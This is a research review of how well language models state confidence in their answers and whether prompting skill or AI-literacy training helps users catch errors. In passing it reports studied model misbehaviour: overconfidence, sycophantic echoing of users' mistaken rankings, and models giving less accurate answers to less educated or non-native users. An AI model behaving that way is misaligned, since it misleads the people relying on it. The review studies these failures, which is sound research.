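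The 0.79 for asking in a separate message probably has little to do with confidence. InternVL3-8B's error under that method was 0.91, which implies that the grader marked nearly all of its answers wrong. The opening message didn't tell the model to give only the answer, so longer replies may have led the grader to make mistakes. The grader, a small language model, was also strict in general, which makes models look more overconfident than they are. It rejected 19 of 77 answers that a human expert accepted, though the sample had an unusually large share of disputed cases.

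Rescaling the ratings worked much better than rewording the request. Byun and colleagues used Platt scaling, which fits a curve to the model's ratings on questions with known answers. If answers rated 90% are right about half the time, the curve changes 90% to about 50%. This reduced the error of the plain percentages from 0.24 to 0.11 on yes/no questions and from 0.42 to 0.10 on open ones. The ranking score didn't change, because Platt scaling keeps the ratings in the same order.

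To improve the ranking, the researchers had to add information from answers to the original image and to a slightly altered copy. They used these to compute a score for how likely the answer was to be a hallucination. Combining this hallucination score with the stated percentages raised the ranking score on open questions by 0.10 on average.

### Asking about every option

Most tests ask a model to rate only the answer it chose, which can hide overconfidence. A model that rates its chosen answers at 80% and gets 80% of them right looks well calibrated, even if it would have rated any other answer at 80% too.

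In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (June 2026), Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense therefore asked about every option. They tested six open models, a smaller and a larger one from each of the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. The questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects with four options per question. They inserted each option in turn as if the model had given it as its answer, then asked the model how confident it was in that answer.

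Only one of the four options is right, so the four ratings should add up to 100%. The average total ranged from 198% to 315%, depending on how the researchers asked. A total of 315% means the model gave the options an average rating of 79%, although only 25% of them are right.

The study also separated two possible causes of the overconfidence, instruction tuning and the chat template. Instruction tuning trains a text predictor to be an assistant that follows requests. The chat template is the hidden formatting that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant. The researchers compared each model before instruction tuning, after tuning without the template, and after tuning with the template. They measured confidence by the probabilities the model gave to the four options.

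The average calibration error was 0.06 before tuning, 0.19 after tuning and 0.22 with the template added. Tuning therefore caused most of the increase, although it also raised accuracy by 3.7 points. The results were less consistent when the researchers explicitly asked the models for their confidence, but the tuned models were again worse calibrated on average than the untuned ones.

The template also matters because it marks whose answer the model is rating. When the researchers moved the same option from the assistant's turn to the user's message, the average stated percentage fell by 18 points and the calibration error fell from 0.61 to 0.43. On a word scale, the error fell from 0.50 to 0.24. The pattern also appeared on mathematics problems and open questions, and in OpenAI's GPT-5.2, whose stated percentages fell by 11 points.

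Sycophancy would have had the opposite effect, making the model more confident in the user's answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats an answer in its own turn as more likely to be right, assuming that it would not have given an answer it doubted.

The size of the improvement is hard to interpret. Because three-quarters of the options are wrong, anything that lowers confidence on every option will reduce the calibration error. The researchers didn't report a ranking score, so the result doesn't show that the models became better at telling right options from wrong ones. The two versions also differed slightly in wording, with "your answer" in one and "the answer" in the other.

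A user can still try the method easily by opening a new chat, pasting in the question and the answer as her own message, and asking how likely the answer is to be right. The rating will probably be lower but still too high, because the four ratings added up to at least 135% on average even when the user supplied the options.

### Phrases instead of percentages

In ordinary conversation, a chatbot would express doubt in words, if at all. *Relying On The Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) found that publicly deployed models tended not to express uncertainty. A user might add to a prompt, "Say 'probably' or 'I'm not sure' wherever that matches how likely you are to be right." The experiments closest to this instruction have the model choose a phrase from a fixed list.

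When a model expresses its confidence in phrases such as "likely", its measured calibration depends partly on the probability assigned to each phrase. Tian and colleagues first converted ChatGPT's phrases into probabilities using a survey of 123 people, which gave a calibration error of 0.166 on the science questions. They then replaced the survey values with the actual accuracy of the answers that carried each phrase on a separate set of questions, and the error fell to 0.064. Part of the miscalibration therefore arose because ChatGPT used the phrases differently from the way people understood them. Readers can't correct for this without a record of how often the model's "likely" answers are right.

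Word scales did not do better than percentages in the 2026 tests. In the medical study, they had a much higher error than percentages on yes/no questions and about the same error on open ones. GPT-5.2's ratings also depended more on whose answer it was rating when it used words. Its ratings on the word scale fell by 22 points when the answer came from the user.

Choosing one phrase to express confidence in a short answer is easier than hedging a full page of prose, where some claims need a "probably" and others don't. These experiments don't show whether a prompt can make a model hedge each claim according to how likely it is to be correct.

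### The components that produce high ratings

Two studies from spring 2026 examined the internal workings of models to find the source of the inflated ratings. In *Wired for Overconfidence* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026), two small chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, answered factual questions and then rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 99.

The researchers took the wrong answers and edited the transcript so that the model appeared to have answered correctly. For example, they changed "architect" to "politician" where the model had misidentified Henry Feilden. They then focused on the cases where the correction made the model much less likely to give a high rating, meaning it had been more confident in the wrong answer than in the right one. They compared the activations before and after the edit to trace which parts of the network pushed toward high ratings.

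A small group of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, accounted for most of the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. Cutting 3,000 of the network's more than 500,000 connections removed 74% to 79% of that preference. Largely the same components were involved across different sets of questions.

In a further test, the researchers replaced "architect" with "priest", which is also wrong, and with "board game", which makes no sense as an occupation. On average, such replacements reduced the preference for high ratings about as much as substituting the correct answer did. These components therefore seem to raise the rating because the answer is the one the model chose, whether or not it is true.

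This explains one kind of overconfidence, not the whole process of rating an answer. The researchers selected cases where the correct answer lowered confidence. In other cases the correct answer raised it, so some part of the network can evidently respond to whether an answer is correct. The ten most important components in those cases were entirely different from the ones in the selected cases.

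Zhao and colleagues also reworded the confidence question in three ways, including "How certain are you that it is correct?" Between six and eight of the ten most important components stayed the same. They ran this check on only one model and one set of questions, but it suggests that rewording often has little effect because the model uses the same components for most versions of the question.

### Why stated confidence comes apart from accuracy

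Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model has a better estimate of its accuracy than the confidence it states. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They trained two simple formulas on a model's activations just before it began its answer. One predicted how often the model would get the question right in 50 attempts, and the other predicted the confidence it would state.

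In Qwen, the accuracy formula explained up to 55% of the variation in accuracy across new questions, and the confidence formula explained up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. Each formula corresponds to a direction in the space of activations, and the similarity between the two directions was below 0.04 on a scale from −1 (opposite) through 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The model's activations therefore contained a fairly good estimate of its chances of answering correctly, but its stated confidence depended mostly on something else.

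Two random directions in such a large space would also have a similarity close to zero. The result therefore shows that the model has no strong link between the two quantities, but not that a mechanism keeps them apart. Miao and Ungar also checked larger groups of directions, which were about as far apart as random ones.

The similarity between the confidence and accuracy directions depended on how the researchers asked for the rating. They found the directions again by a different method, comparing the average activations for high and low confidence and for high and low accuracy. When they asked the model only for a rating and told it not to solve the problem, the similarity was as high as 0.26. When they asked for both a rating and a solution, it was as low as −0.63, so activations associated with higher confidence tended to be associated with lower accuracy.

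Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the model mistakes effort for confidence. Their setup makes that explanation doubtful. In the combined prompt, they asked for the rating before the solution, and they read the activations before the model had written anything. The request for both tasks was apparently enough to cause the conflict, without any written reasoning.

Miao and Ungar didn't compare how well calibrated the ratings were under the two prompts, so their results don't show that users should ask for the rating separately. In the medical study, asking for a percentage in a separate message after the answer brought no improvement on yes/no questions, where the grading problem is less of a concern.

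### Repair by prompt or inside the model

If the model already contains a good estimate of its accuracy, one repair is to read that estimate and adjust the stated confidence to match. For each question, Miao and Ungar used their accuracy formula to set a target, then shifted the activations along the confidence direction until the model would, on average, state that number. They compared the result with SteerConf, a prompting method that asks the same question in a range of cautious and confident wordings and combines the ratings.

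| Model | Plain request for a rating | SteerConf | Shifted activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 |

The figures are calibration errors in percentage points on mathematics problems. The prompting method reduced the error for two models but made Llama's three times worse, while shifting the activations reduced it for all three. The shift depends on an estimate not reflected in the plain rating, so it can improve how the ratings rank answers as well as their average. But it takes a lot of computation, since the researchers averaged 50 ratings for every question.

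Zhao and colleagues applied the same correction to every question by weakening the components that push ratings up. On PopQA's short factual questions, this cut Llama-3.2-3B's calibration error from 0.57 to 0.02. A weaker correction left a larger error of 0.06 but had a better Brier score (0.146 compared with 0.161). The Brier score also depends on how well the ratings separate right answers from wrong ones, so the stronger correction apparently made the ratings better on average but worse at separating the two.

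Platt scaling, which changes nothing inside the model, had lower error than these interventions in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons. A developer who only wants the average rating to match the model's accuracy can therefore rescale the ratings, given suitable questions with known answers. Looking inside the model is more useful for finding information missing from the ratings.

Someone using a commercial chatbot can't do either. She can ask for alternatives, repeat the question or present the answer as her own, and the chatbot may give a lower confidence number. But none of these prompts connects that number directly to the model's internal estimate of its accuracy. The experiments on internals used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the number and the internal estimate may be more closely connected in the largest commercial models. However, GPT-5.2's greater confidence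 in its own answers suggests that it has at least part of the same problem.

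## Studies of whether the result depends on who writes the prompt

In the experiments so far, researchers wrote the prompts and could score different wordings against known answers. Someone using a chatbot at home usually can't do this, because they have only one question and don't know the correct answer.

### Early attempts by beginners

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, studied people without AI expertise attempting to design prompts for a chatbot. The participants tried whatever occurred to them instead of testing systematically, and drew general conclusions from one or two successes or failures.

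Judging a prompt by a single trial is unreliable because a prompt rarely works every time. Suppose an instruction stops a model from inventing an answer on 60% of questions. Someone who tries it once will probably see it work and may then trust it everywhere, but she has a 40% chance of seeing it fail, and may then give up on an instruction that usually helps. She would learn much more by trying it on 20 questions, but only if she already knew the answers.

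Beginners can struggle with prompting even when they know whether each prompt worked. In *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other*, Babe, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) had 120 beginning programmers write prompts for a code-generating model. The beginners struggled to write and edit their prompts, even though the problems matched their skill level and a program automatically checked whether the code was correct.

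### Pupils who could not tell a good prompt from a vague one

Abdelghani, Murayama and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Understanding*, tested how well 63 French pupils aged 14 and 15 could recognize and write good prompts. Each pupil worked on six science problems with ChatGPT 3.5. Every problem came with a suggested prompt, which was either clear and specific or deliberately vague. The pupils judged the suggestion, then used it or wrote their own. They could ask as many further questions as they liked before explaining the answer in their own words.

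The researchers scored the judgments using d′, which compares a pupil's approval rates for good and vague prompts. A pupil who can't tell the two apart scores zero. The average was 0.19, which was not significantly different from zero. A pupil who approved 60% of the good prompts and 53% of the vague ones would get roughly that score.

The difference the pupils missed had a large effect on what ChatGPT wrote:

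| Prompt the pupil used | Share of answers with a clear, in-depth explanation |
|---|---|
| Good suggestion | 84% |
| Pupil's own prompt | 39% |
| Vague suggestion | 31% |

The same team wrote the suggestions and graded the answers, which may have favored the good suggestions, but the gap is wide. The pupils' own prompts did only slightly better than prompts designed to be poor. Spotting a poor prompt didn't help much, since pupils still used 76% of the suggestions they had judged inefficient.

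Abdelghani and colleagues also report that the pupils failed to notice weak answers, giving the middle or top rating to 71% of them and 76% of the good ones. But the middle rating meant that the answer was general or incomplete, which fairly describes a weak answer, so these percentages mainly show that pupils seldom chose the lowest rating.

The evidence that the pupils stopped too early is clearer. Together they sent about 400 questions. Only 22 were follow-ups, and those came from 14 pupils. Even after correctly rating an answer as unsatisfactory, pupils asked a follow-up question less than a third of the time. About half of their final explanations were correct.

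Pupils with a more positive attitude to AI were worse at judging prompts, and those who reported planning and monitoring their own learning were somewhat better. These are correlations, so they don't show that making pupils more skeptical would improve their judgment. The study graded answers on depth, not truth, so it shows that pupils' prompts produced less useful answers, but not whether they produced more hallucinations. It also used ChatGPT 3.5, which was far weaker than current models.

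### The same model with and without a user

Another way to measure what users contribute is to compare a model's results when tested alone with the results ordinary people get using it. Bean, Payne and colleagues did this with 1,298 UK adults in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Nature Medicine, February 2026). Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who develops a terrible headache at the cinema. Participants had to choose a level of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions behind their choice. Three groups each used one model, either GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines and trusted websites.

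The researchers counted how often at least one relevant condition came up at each stage:

| Stage | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model's replies to participants | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The control group had 1.76 times the chatbot users' odds of naming a relevant condition. The models alone were right about the level of care 56.3% of the time. The chatbot users were right less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the control group.

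A better prompt could have prevented some of the loss between the first and second rows. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 of them the opening message left out information the model needed. In 7 of those 16, the participant supplied more later. Two people described similar headaches to GPT-4o, which told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which doctors treat as a warning sign.

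The loss between the second and third rows was at least as large, and it happened after the model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were relevant. Participants listed 1.33 conditions, of which 39% were relevant, so they were hardly better than chance at picking the right ones. Part of the drop comes from the scoring, which required only one relevant condition, because a shorter list is less likely to include one.

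*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison on 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. On its own, GPT-4o was 25 percentage points more accurate than the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B. The gap shrank to 9 points when people used the chatbot from the start, and to 5 points when they first tried the question themselves.

To find out why accuracy dropped, the researchers looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly 50 times out of 50 but that people using it got wrong. GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36% of those conversations, a wrong answer in 21%, and no clear answer in 43%. In 69% of the conversations, the person's first real prompt was not a close restatement of the question. Often it was a related question that left out something essential, such as a number in a math problem.

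In *ChatBench*, most of the loss came before the model answered, whereas in the medical trial at least half came afterwards. The type of question may explain the difference, since it is easier to match an answer to one of four options than to choose among several possible illnesses. The type of question also limits what *ChatBench* can show about skill, because the best strategy was probably to copy the whole question. Someone with a real headache has no such text to copy and may not know which symptoms matter.

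Users also corrected some errors. With Llama, people did better than the model alone on 44% of questions and worse on 39%. With GPT-4o, they did better on 15% and worse on 57%. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes for people to catch, but people can still leave information out of their questions.

Neither study trained anyone to prompt or included a group of skilled prompters. Both measured the gap in results between a complete question and an ordinary conversation, so they can't show how much of that gap prompting skill would close.

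### What experts do differently

Expertise could help people write the prompt or judge the answer. In *ChatBench* and the medical trial, people lost accuracy by asking incomplete questions, but novices don't always do this. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?* (2025), a study of people taking an exam with an AI assistant, novices often repeated the exam question almost word for word, despite instructions not to copy and paste. Their queries were longer than the experts' and contained more jargon. The experts were more likely to recognize hallucinations and ignore them, so at least part of their advantage came from knowing the subject when they read the answer.

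A small comparison in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026) also suggests that laypeople find it hard to judge answers. Ten laypeople and five physicians rated the same medical answers from several models. The laypeople gave all the models similarly favorable ratings. For ChatGPT, the answers that the physicians rated as more accurate and complete tended to be the ones laypeople found harder to understand.

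*ChatGPT and low back pain* compared six types of prompt on common patient questions. Only the prompt asking for a fourth-grade reading level produced answers that met guidelines for readable health information, but it also made them less accurate. The difference in accuracy between prompt types was statistically significant but small, with prompt type accounting for about 3% of the variation, judging by the reported test statistic.

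Answers can also depend on who is asking, regardless of prompting technique. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) tested three leading models of the time in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*. The models gave less accurate and less truthful answers to users with lower English proficiency or less education and to users from outside the US. Prompting lessons would not remove a difference that comes from how the model responds to the person.

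Professional knowledge doesn't fully protect users from bad answers. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that clinicians could lead a model to either kind of recommendation. An expert with a mistaken diagnosis in mind can state it convincingly in the prompt.

None of these studies had skilled and unskilled prompters ask about the same facts and then compared the false-answer rates.

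### Training people not to lead the model

*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) reports the most relevant trial, which tested whether people could learn to write prompts that kept their own mistakes out of the model's advice. The 60 participants had an average age of 50 and little experience with chatbots. They completed four survival-ranking tasks, in which they imagined an emergency and ranked items by usefulness.

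For each task, participants first made their own ranking, then discussed it with GPT-4o and submitted a final version. They did two tasks before the training and two after. The researchers compared the rankings with experts' rankings, giving more weight to items near the top. When GPT-4o didn't state a final ranking, another model extracted one from the conversation, and the researchers checked a tenth of the conversations by hand.

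All 60 participants watched a video about how language models work and their tendency toward sycophancy. Then 28 of them watched a second video with five general guidelines on writing clear, structured prompts. The other 32 watched one that explained how to notice when a model is merely agreeing and gave five strategies against this, including leaving personal assumptions out of the prompt, asking for criticism and requesting evidence.

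Participants who started with worse rankings got worse advice. The first rankings contained 2.21 wrong items on average across participants, and every four additional wrong items were associated with about one more wrong item in GPT-4o's recommendations. The more of a participant's wrong items reappeared in the advice, the less accurate their final ranking was.

Koyuturk and colleagues interpret this as users' errors passing into the advice. That is plausible, but people and GPT-4o may simply rate some of the same items as useful. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would need to know how GPT-4o ranks the items without seeing anyone's list, which they don't report.

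The sycophancy training clearly reduced one kind of copying, in which GPT-4o put a wrong item at exactly the same rank as the participant had. Compared with the change in the general group, the odds ratio was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.73). If the rate of exact copying would otherwise have been 40%, for instance, this odds ratio would lower it to about 15%.

The training had no detectable effect on final accuracy or on how many wrong items GPT-4o repeated at any rank. It may have moved a useless item from second place to fifth without removing it from the list. The trial was too small to rule out a useful effect. Given the standard error for repeated items, the specific training could have nearly halved the odds of repetition or more than doubled them.

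GPT-4o's ranking of the wrong items also matched the participants' ranking less closely after the sycophancy training. But the sycophancy group had started with a closer match than the general group, so some of the drop could be regression to the mean.

Both groups learned about sycophancy, so the trial can compare the two kinds of training with each other but not with no training. Accuracy didn't detectably improve after the training, so there is no sign that the shared warning helped. The researchers had not yet analyzed which strategies people used. The specific advice may not work well, or participants may have understood it and still told GPT-4o their rankings.

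### Leaving the prompt to the developer

A developer can put a mitigation prompt in the system prompt, so that users benefit without knowing it is there. The developer could also tell the model to ask for missing information, which could help with the incomplete questions in the medical trial.

Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, tested such an instruction on July 28, 2026 with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They wrote four cases that each open with a vague, misspelled message such as "leg sore maybe pulled it". Later messages reveal the danger. In the leg case, they mention a swollen calf after a long journey, which could mean a blood clot. The system prompt contained nothing specific to these cases. It told the model to ask the questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, to challenge risky plans,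 to recommend a level of care and to write a short summary for a clinician.

| Behavior | No system prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asked at least three questions about urgency in the first reply | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Corrected a risky plan | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Wrote a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

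The patient's messages were the same in both conditions, so the improvement required no skill from the user. But these messages revealed the important facts at set points, whatever the model asked. The researchers therefore reran two of the cases with another model playing a patient who gave medical details only when asked.

One of these patients had diabetes, was vomiting and had skipped an insulin injection, which can lead to a life-threatening complication. The instruction got the models to ask questions first, but the diabetes did not come up in any of the three conversations with the instruction before a scripted message revealed the skipped injection. It came up before that message in one of the three conversations without the instruction. Once the models knew about the skipped injection, they all recognized the danger.

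This is a demonstration with four cases and one run per model and condition, so it can't show how often the instruction works. It had no harmless cases, so it also can't show whether the instruction would alarm people with minor complaints. Results from simulated patients call for caution too. When Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with a model, it named a relevant condition in 61% of cases, far more often than the real participants did, and its scores didn't predict which scenarios real people would find difficult.

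A system prompt also applies to everyone who uses the app. A warning about false assumptions made two small models object to sound questions, and if a system prompt has this effect, every user gets the mistaken objections. A developer can measure the effect before release and adjust the wording, which an individual user can hardly do.

Better training can also reduce the need for prompting skill. If a model has learned to respond to stated thresholds, as the one He and colleagues trained has, a developer could set the threshold in the system prompt. But setting a threshold can't supply a symptom the user has left out.

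### Whether newer models need less skill

Some evidence suggests that elaborate prompts matter less than they used to. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) tested a prompt that combined step-by-step reasoning with strict rules on grade-school math problems. GPT-4o scored 97% with this prompt and 93% with a plain instruction to reason step by step. GPT-5 did better with the plain instruction. The GPT-4o comparison used only 100 problems, so the four-point difference could easily be chance.

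*Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (2026) found that the trend differs between companies' models. On programming tasks, adding worked examples or instructions to reason gave newer GPT models little benefit and sometimes made them worse. In Alibaba's Qwen models, these techniques still had a substantial effect, which often grew from one generation to the next. For reasoning models, *Evaluating GPT- and Reasoning-based Large Language Models on Physics Olympiad Problems* (2025) repeats advice to use straightforward prompts, because instructions to reason step by step may hinder them.

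These results concern techniques for getting more correct solutions in mathematics, physics and programming. They don't show that newer models need less help to avoid hallucination. In the experiments with invented medical details, the one-line caution helped GPT-5, the newer model, even more than it helped GPT-4o. The person writing the prompt needs to know that sentence but doesn't need much skill to add it.

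The studies that compared a model alone with the same model used by real people tested GPT-4o and other models from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether real users will benefit. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues told ChatGPT, running GPT-5.5, about vomiting and possible food poisoning. The reply recommended fluids, bland food and rest, listed warning signs, and included a question about other medical conditions only at the end. A patient who stopped reading before that question would not have known to mention diabetes.

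## Trials that taught people about prompting and model errors

Researchers can test whether learning to prompt makes people check answers more or less by teaching prompting to one group but not another, giving both groups a mix of right and wrong answers, and recording which answers they accept. Few trials come close to this design, and most of those that do taught prompting and warned about errors in the same lesson.

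### A four-minute text

The trial closest to this report's topic is Puppart and Aru (2025), *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*. In October 2024, they randomly assigned 36 final-year pupils from Estonian high schools to read one of two texts. The control text introduced ChatGPT and its strengths. The other text added an explanation of how the model predicts the next word, advice on writing prompts, and screenshots of invented facts and failed logic problems. It ended with three tips: ask the same question several times, ask for the reasoning, and verify facts elsewhere. Pupils spent an average of 4.3 minutes on this text and 0.9 minutes on the control text.

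Immediately afterwards, each pupil saw eight mathematics puzzles with screenshots of GPT-4o's solutions. Four solutions were right and four were wrong, including one that gave an object a weight of −200 grams. Pupils decided whether to use each solution. If they decided not to, they chose from four other answers.

| | Control text (17 pupils) | Text on errors and prompting (19 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
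| Accepted wrong solutions | 55.9% | 48.7% |
| Rejected right solutions | 19.1% | 36.8% |

Only the increase in rejected correct solutions was statistically significant. Pupils made an average of 3.0 bad decisions out of eight after the control text and 3.4 after the longer one. The gap between how often they accepted correct and incorrect solutions narrowed from 25 points to 14. With so few pupils, the narrowing could be chance, but it doesn't suggest that the text helped them tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.

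Rejecting a wrong solution didn't help pupils much either. They did so 69 times but then picked the right answer only 22 times (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options.

### Why 36 pupils are too few

The lack of a significant fall in accepted errors is only weak evidence that the text failed. Some pupils accepted every wrong solution and others none, so the average for a group of 17 or 19 depends heavily on who is in it. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the reported averages and standard deviations runs from a 27-point reduction in accepted errors, which would have cut overreliance by about half, to a 13-point increase.

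With this sample, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a reduction in accepted errors only if the true reduction was at least about 28 points. Detecting a true reduction of 7 points with the same reliability would take more than 500 pupils. Puppart and Aru expect that a larger trial would not find a large effect, but their data are still consistent with one. The estimated increase in rejected correct solutions is also imprecise, with an interval from about 2 to 33 points.

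The researchers also excluded five pupils who had read the longer text in under 30 seconds. They applied no such rule to the control group, so the comparison probably favored the text by removing its least careful readers. On the other hand, pupils saw only screenshots and could not write prompts, so they could not use much of what they had read in the test.

Pupils who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong solutions, which Puppart and Aru take as support for slow, analytical thinking. But those who took longer over the right solutions also rejected more of them. Slower pupils may therefore have been more suspicious in general rather than better at finding mistakes.

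Earlier texts had seemed to work better. Puppart and Aru cite an experiment by Chiang and Yin (2021) in which a short text warned people that an AI system performs worse on data unlike what it has seen before. The warning significantly reduced overreliance. In another experiment they cite, by Morrill and Noetel (2023), a five-minute AI literacy text reduced both overreliance and underreliance. Such experiments used simulated AI systems, not chatbots, and people may trust the two differently. A chatbot also gives a fluent argument for its answer, which could make a general warning easier to forget.

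### Teaching people where a model fails

Chiang and Yin warned people about when to be suspicious, whereas a general warning that chatbots make mistakes applies equally to every answer. Mozannar and colleagues (2023) tried to teach more specific rules. They used a program to find the kinds of question a model tends to get wrong, then taught people these patterns. Afterwards, people classified images more accurately with help from an image-recognition model, but did no better on exam questions with help from GPT-3.5-turbo.

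Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, suspected that accuracy was the wrong measure, because a person who correctly avoids the model may be unable to answer the question alone, as the Estonian pupils often were. The researchers therefore asked 20 people, doctoral students in language processing and their friends, whether they would use the model for each of 20 questions. They then taught the participants the patterns from the earlier study and asked about the same questions again.

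Eighteen of the 20 became better at predicting when the model would fail, but the results differed greatly between subjects:

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

In the subjects where predictions got worse, people seem to have applied a rule to questions it didn't fit. The study had no comparison group that wasn't taught, and everyone saw the questions twice, so some of the improvement could have come from seeing them again. It also measured whether people would consult the model, not whether they would notice an error in a persuasive answer.

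Such rules also go out of date when the model changes. Stringham and colleagues looked for school mathematics skills on which a model was wrong at least a third of the time. GPT-3.5-turbo had five such skills, which accounted for 38% of its errors, while GPT-4o had one, which accounted for 11%. If better models make more scattered mistakes, fewer of those mistakes will fit a rule that people can memorize.

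### A workshop with practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that gave pupils in a French middle school more time and more to do. It used the science problems from the earlier study in which pupils couldn't tell good prompts from vague ones. Two days before the test, 76 pupils attended a two-hour workshop and 40 did not. The school timetable determined which classes attended.

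The workshop began with how language models produce text and why a fluent answer can be wrong. Pupils then discussed common problems in models' answers. In small groups, they took a goal and a first prompt, predicted whether the prompt would work, tried it, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or asked another question. None of these exercises used the science problems from the test.

In the test, pupils solved six problems with a chatbot, usually GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half of the prompts were vague.

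| Outcome | No workshop | Workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a vague prompt | 66.7% | 51.5% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 79.2% | 74.4% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a vague prompt | 27.9% | 59.2% |
| Average score out of 20 | 10.3 | 11.4 |

The clearest change was in follow-up questions, which more than doubled. The pupils' ability to tell good prompts from vague ones improved only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop mainly made pupils more likely to act when they noticed a problem.

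When untrained pupils replaced a good prompt with their own, their answers scored 4.3 points lower than on problems where they kept a good prompt. The workshop group's answers scored 1.6 points higher when they replaced a good prompt than when they kept one. The untrained group's figure is based on only about 25 replaced prompts, but it suggests that telling people to distrust a prompt can backfire if they don't know what a prompt needs to contain.

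The workshop group's judgments of the chatbot's answers also depended more on whether the prompt had been good or vague. Clerc and colleagues interpret this as better judgment. They didn't collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they used the type of prompt as a proxy for the quality of the answer. They had confirmed that the vague prompts tended to produce poor answers, but a poor answer may be incomplete rather than false.

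A more serious weakness is that the study assigned pupils by class. Pupils in one class share teachers and may resemble each other in ability, and the researchers had no earlier measure of ability in science. They analysed the pupils as independent cases, which makes the results look more certain than they are. Pupils who did not take the workshop had no other lesson in its place. Some of the extra follow-up questions may have come from pupils who guessed what the researchers hoped to see.

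The evidence for a difference in scores would be weak even without these problems. The researchers' rank-based test gave a p-value of 0.04, but a 95% confidence interval for the difference in averages, calculated from the reported standard deviations, runs from −0.2 to 2.4 points, which includes zero.

Asking a follow-up question is a way to check a chatbot's answer, but the reply comes from the same model. In this test, pupils needed follow-up questions mainly to get missing detail, not to find out whether a statement was true. Clerc and colleagues explicitly excluded checking against outside sources from both the workshop and the measurements. The trial therefore gives fairly good evidence that teaching can make pupils question a chatbot more after two days, but no evidence on whether they consult outside sources.

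### Reading compared with practice, six weeks later

Differences between the Estonian and French trials make it hard to tell whether practice works better than reading. The workshop lasted almost 30 times as long as the reading, and the pupils' ages, the tasks and the outcomes also differed. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) compared practice and reading directly in an introductory programming course at the University of Toronto Mississauga.

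Researchers randomly assigned all 1,024 enrolled students to one of four lessons on asking a chatbot for help with learning instead of for the solution. The results cover the 431 students who completed every stage. The shortest lesson was a two-sentence reminder to use the chatbot as a tutor. The other three lessons used the same three scenarios. In one, students read example prompts. In another, they chose the parts of a prompt from lists. In the third, they chose the parts and then wrote them out with automated feedback.

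The researchers scored students' prompts on six features, such as stating their level, describing where they were stuck, and telling the chatbot what not to give away.

| Lesson | Median time | Score before | Score right after | Score six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sentence reminder | 0.9 minutes | 24% | 32% | 31% |
| Reading example prompts | 3.1 minutes | 24% | 64% | 39% |
| Choosing parts of a prompt | 11 minutes | 24% | 69% | 40% |
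| Choosing and writing, with feedback | 37 minutes | 23% | 74% | 47% |

Reading examples for three minutes produced most of the immediate improvement. Writing prompts took 12 times as long and left students with a larger improvement after six weeks, though about half of the initial gain had disappeared by then. The last test was a single question that students answered on paper during their final exam, so the different conditions may partly explain the drop.

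Every group received some instruction, so the small lasting gain after the reminder could have come from a term of using chatbots and learning to program. This doesn't affect the comparison between the lessons, because all four groups took the same course.

Xiao and colleagues scored the content of students' prompts, but not the answers a chatbot would have given or whether students checked them. Students' confidence in using chatbots for learning rose more after the three longer lessons than after the reminder, and final exam scores didn't differ significantly between the groups. Greater confidence could lead people to check less, but this trial doesn't show whether it did. It shows that some prompting skill can last six weeks, which is only one step toward changing how people rely on chatbots.

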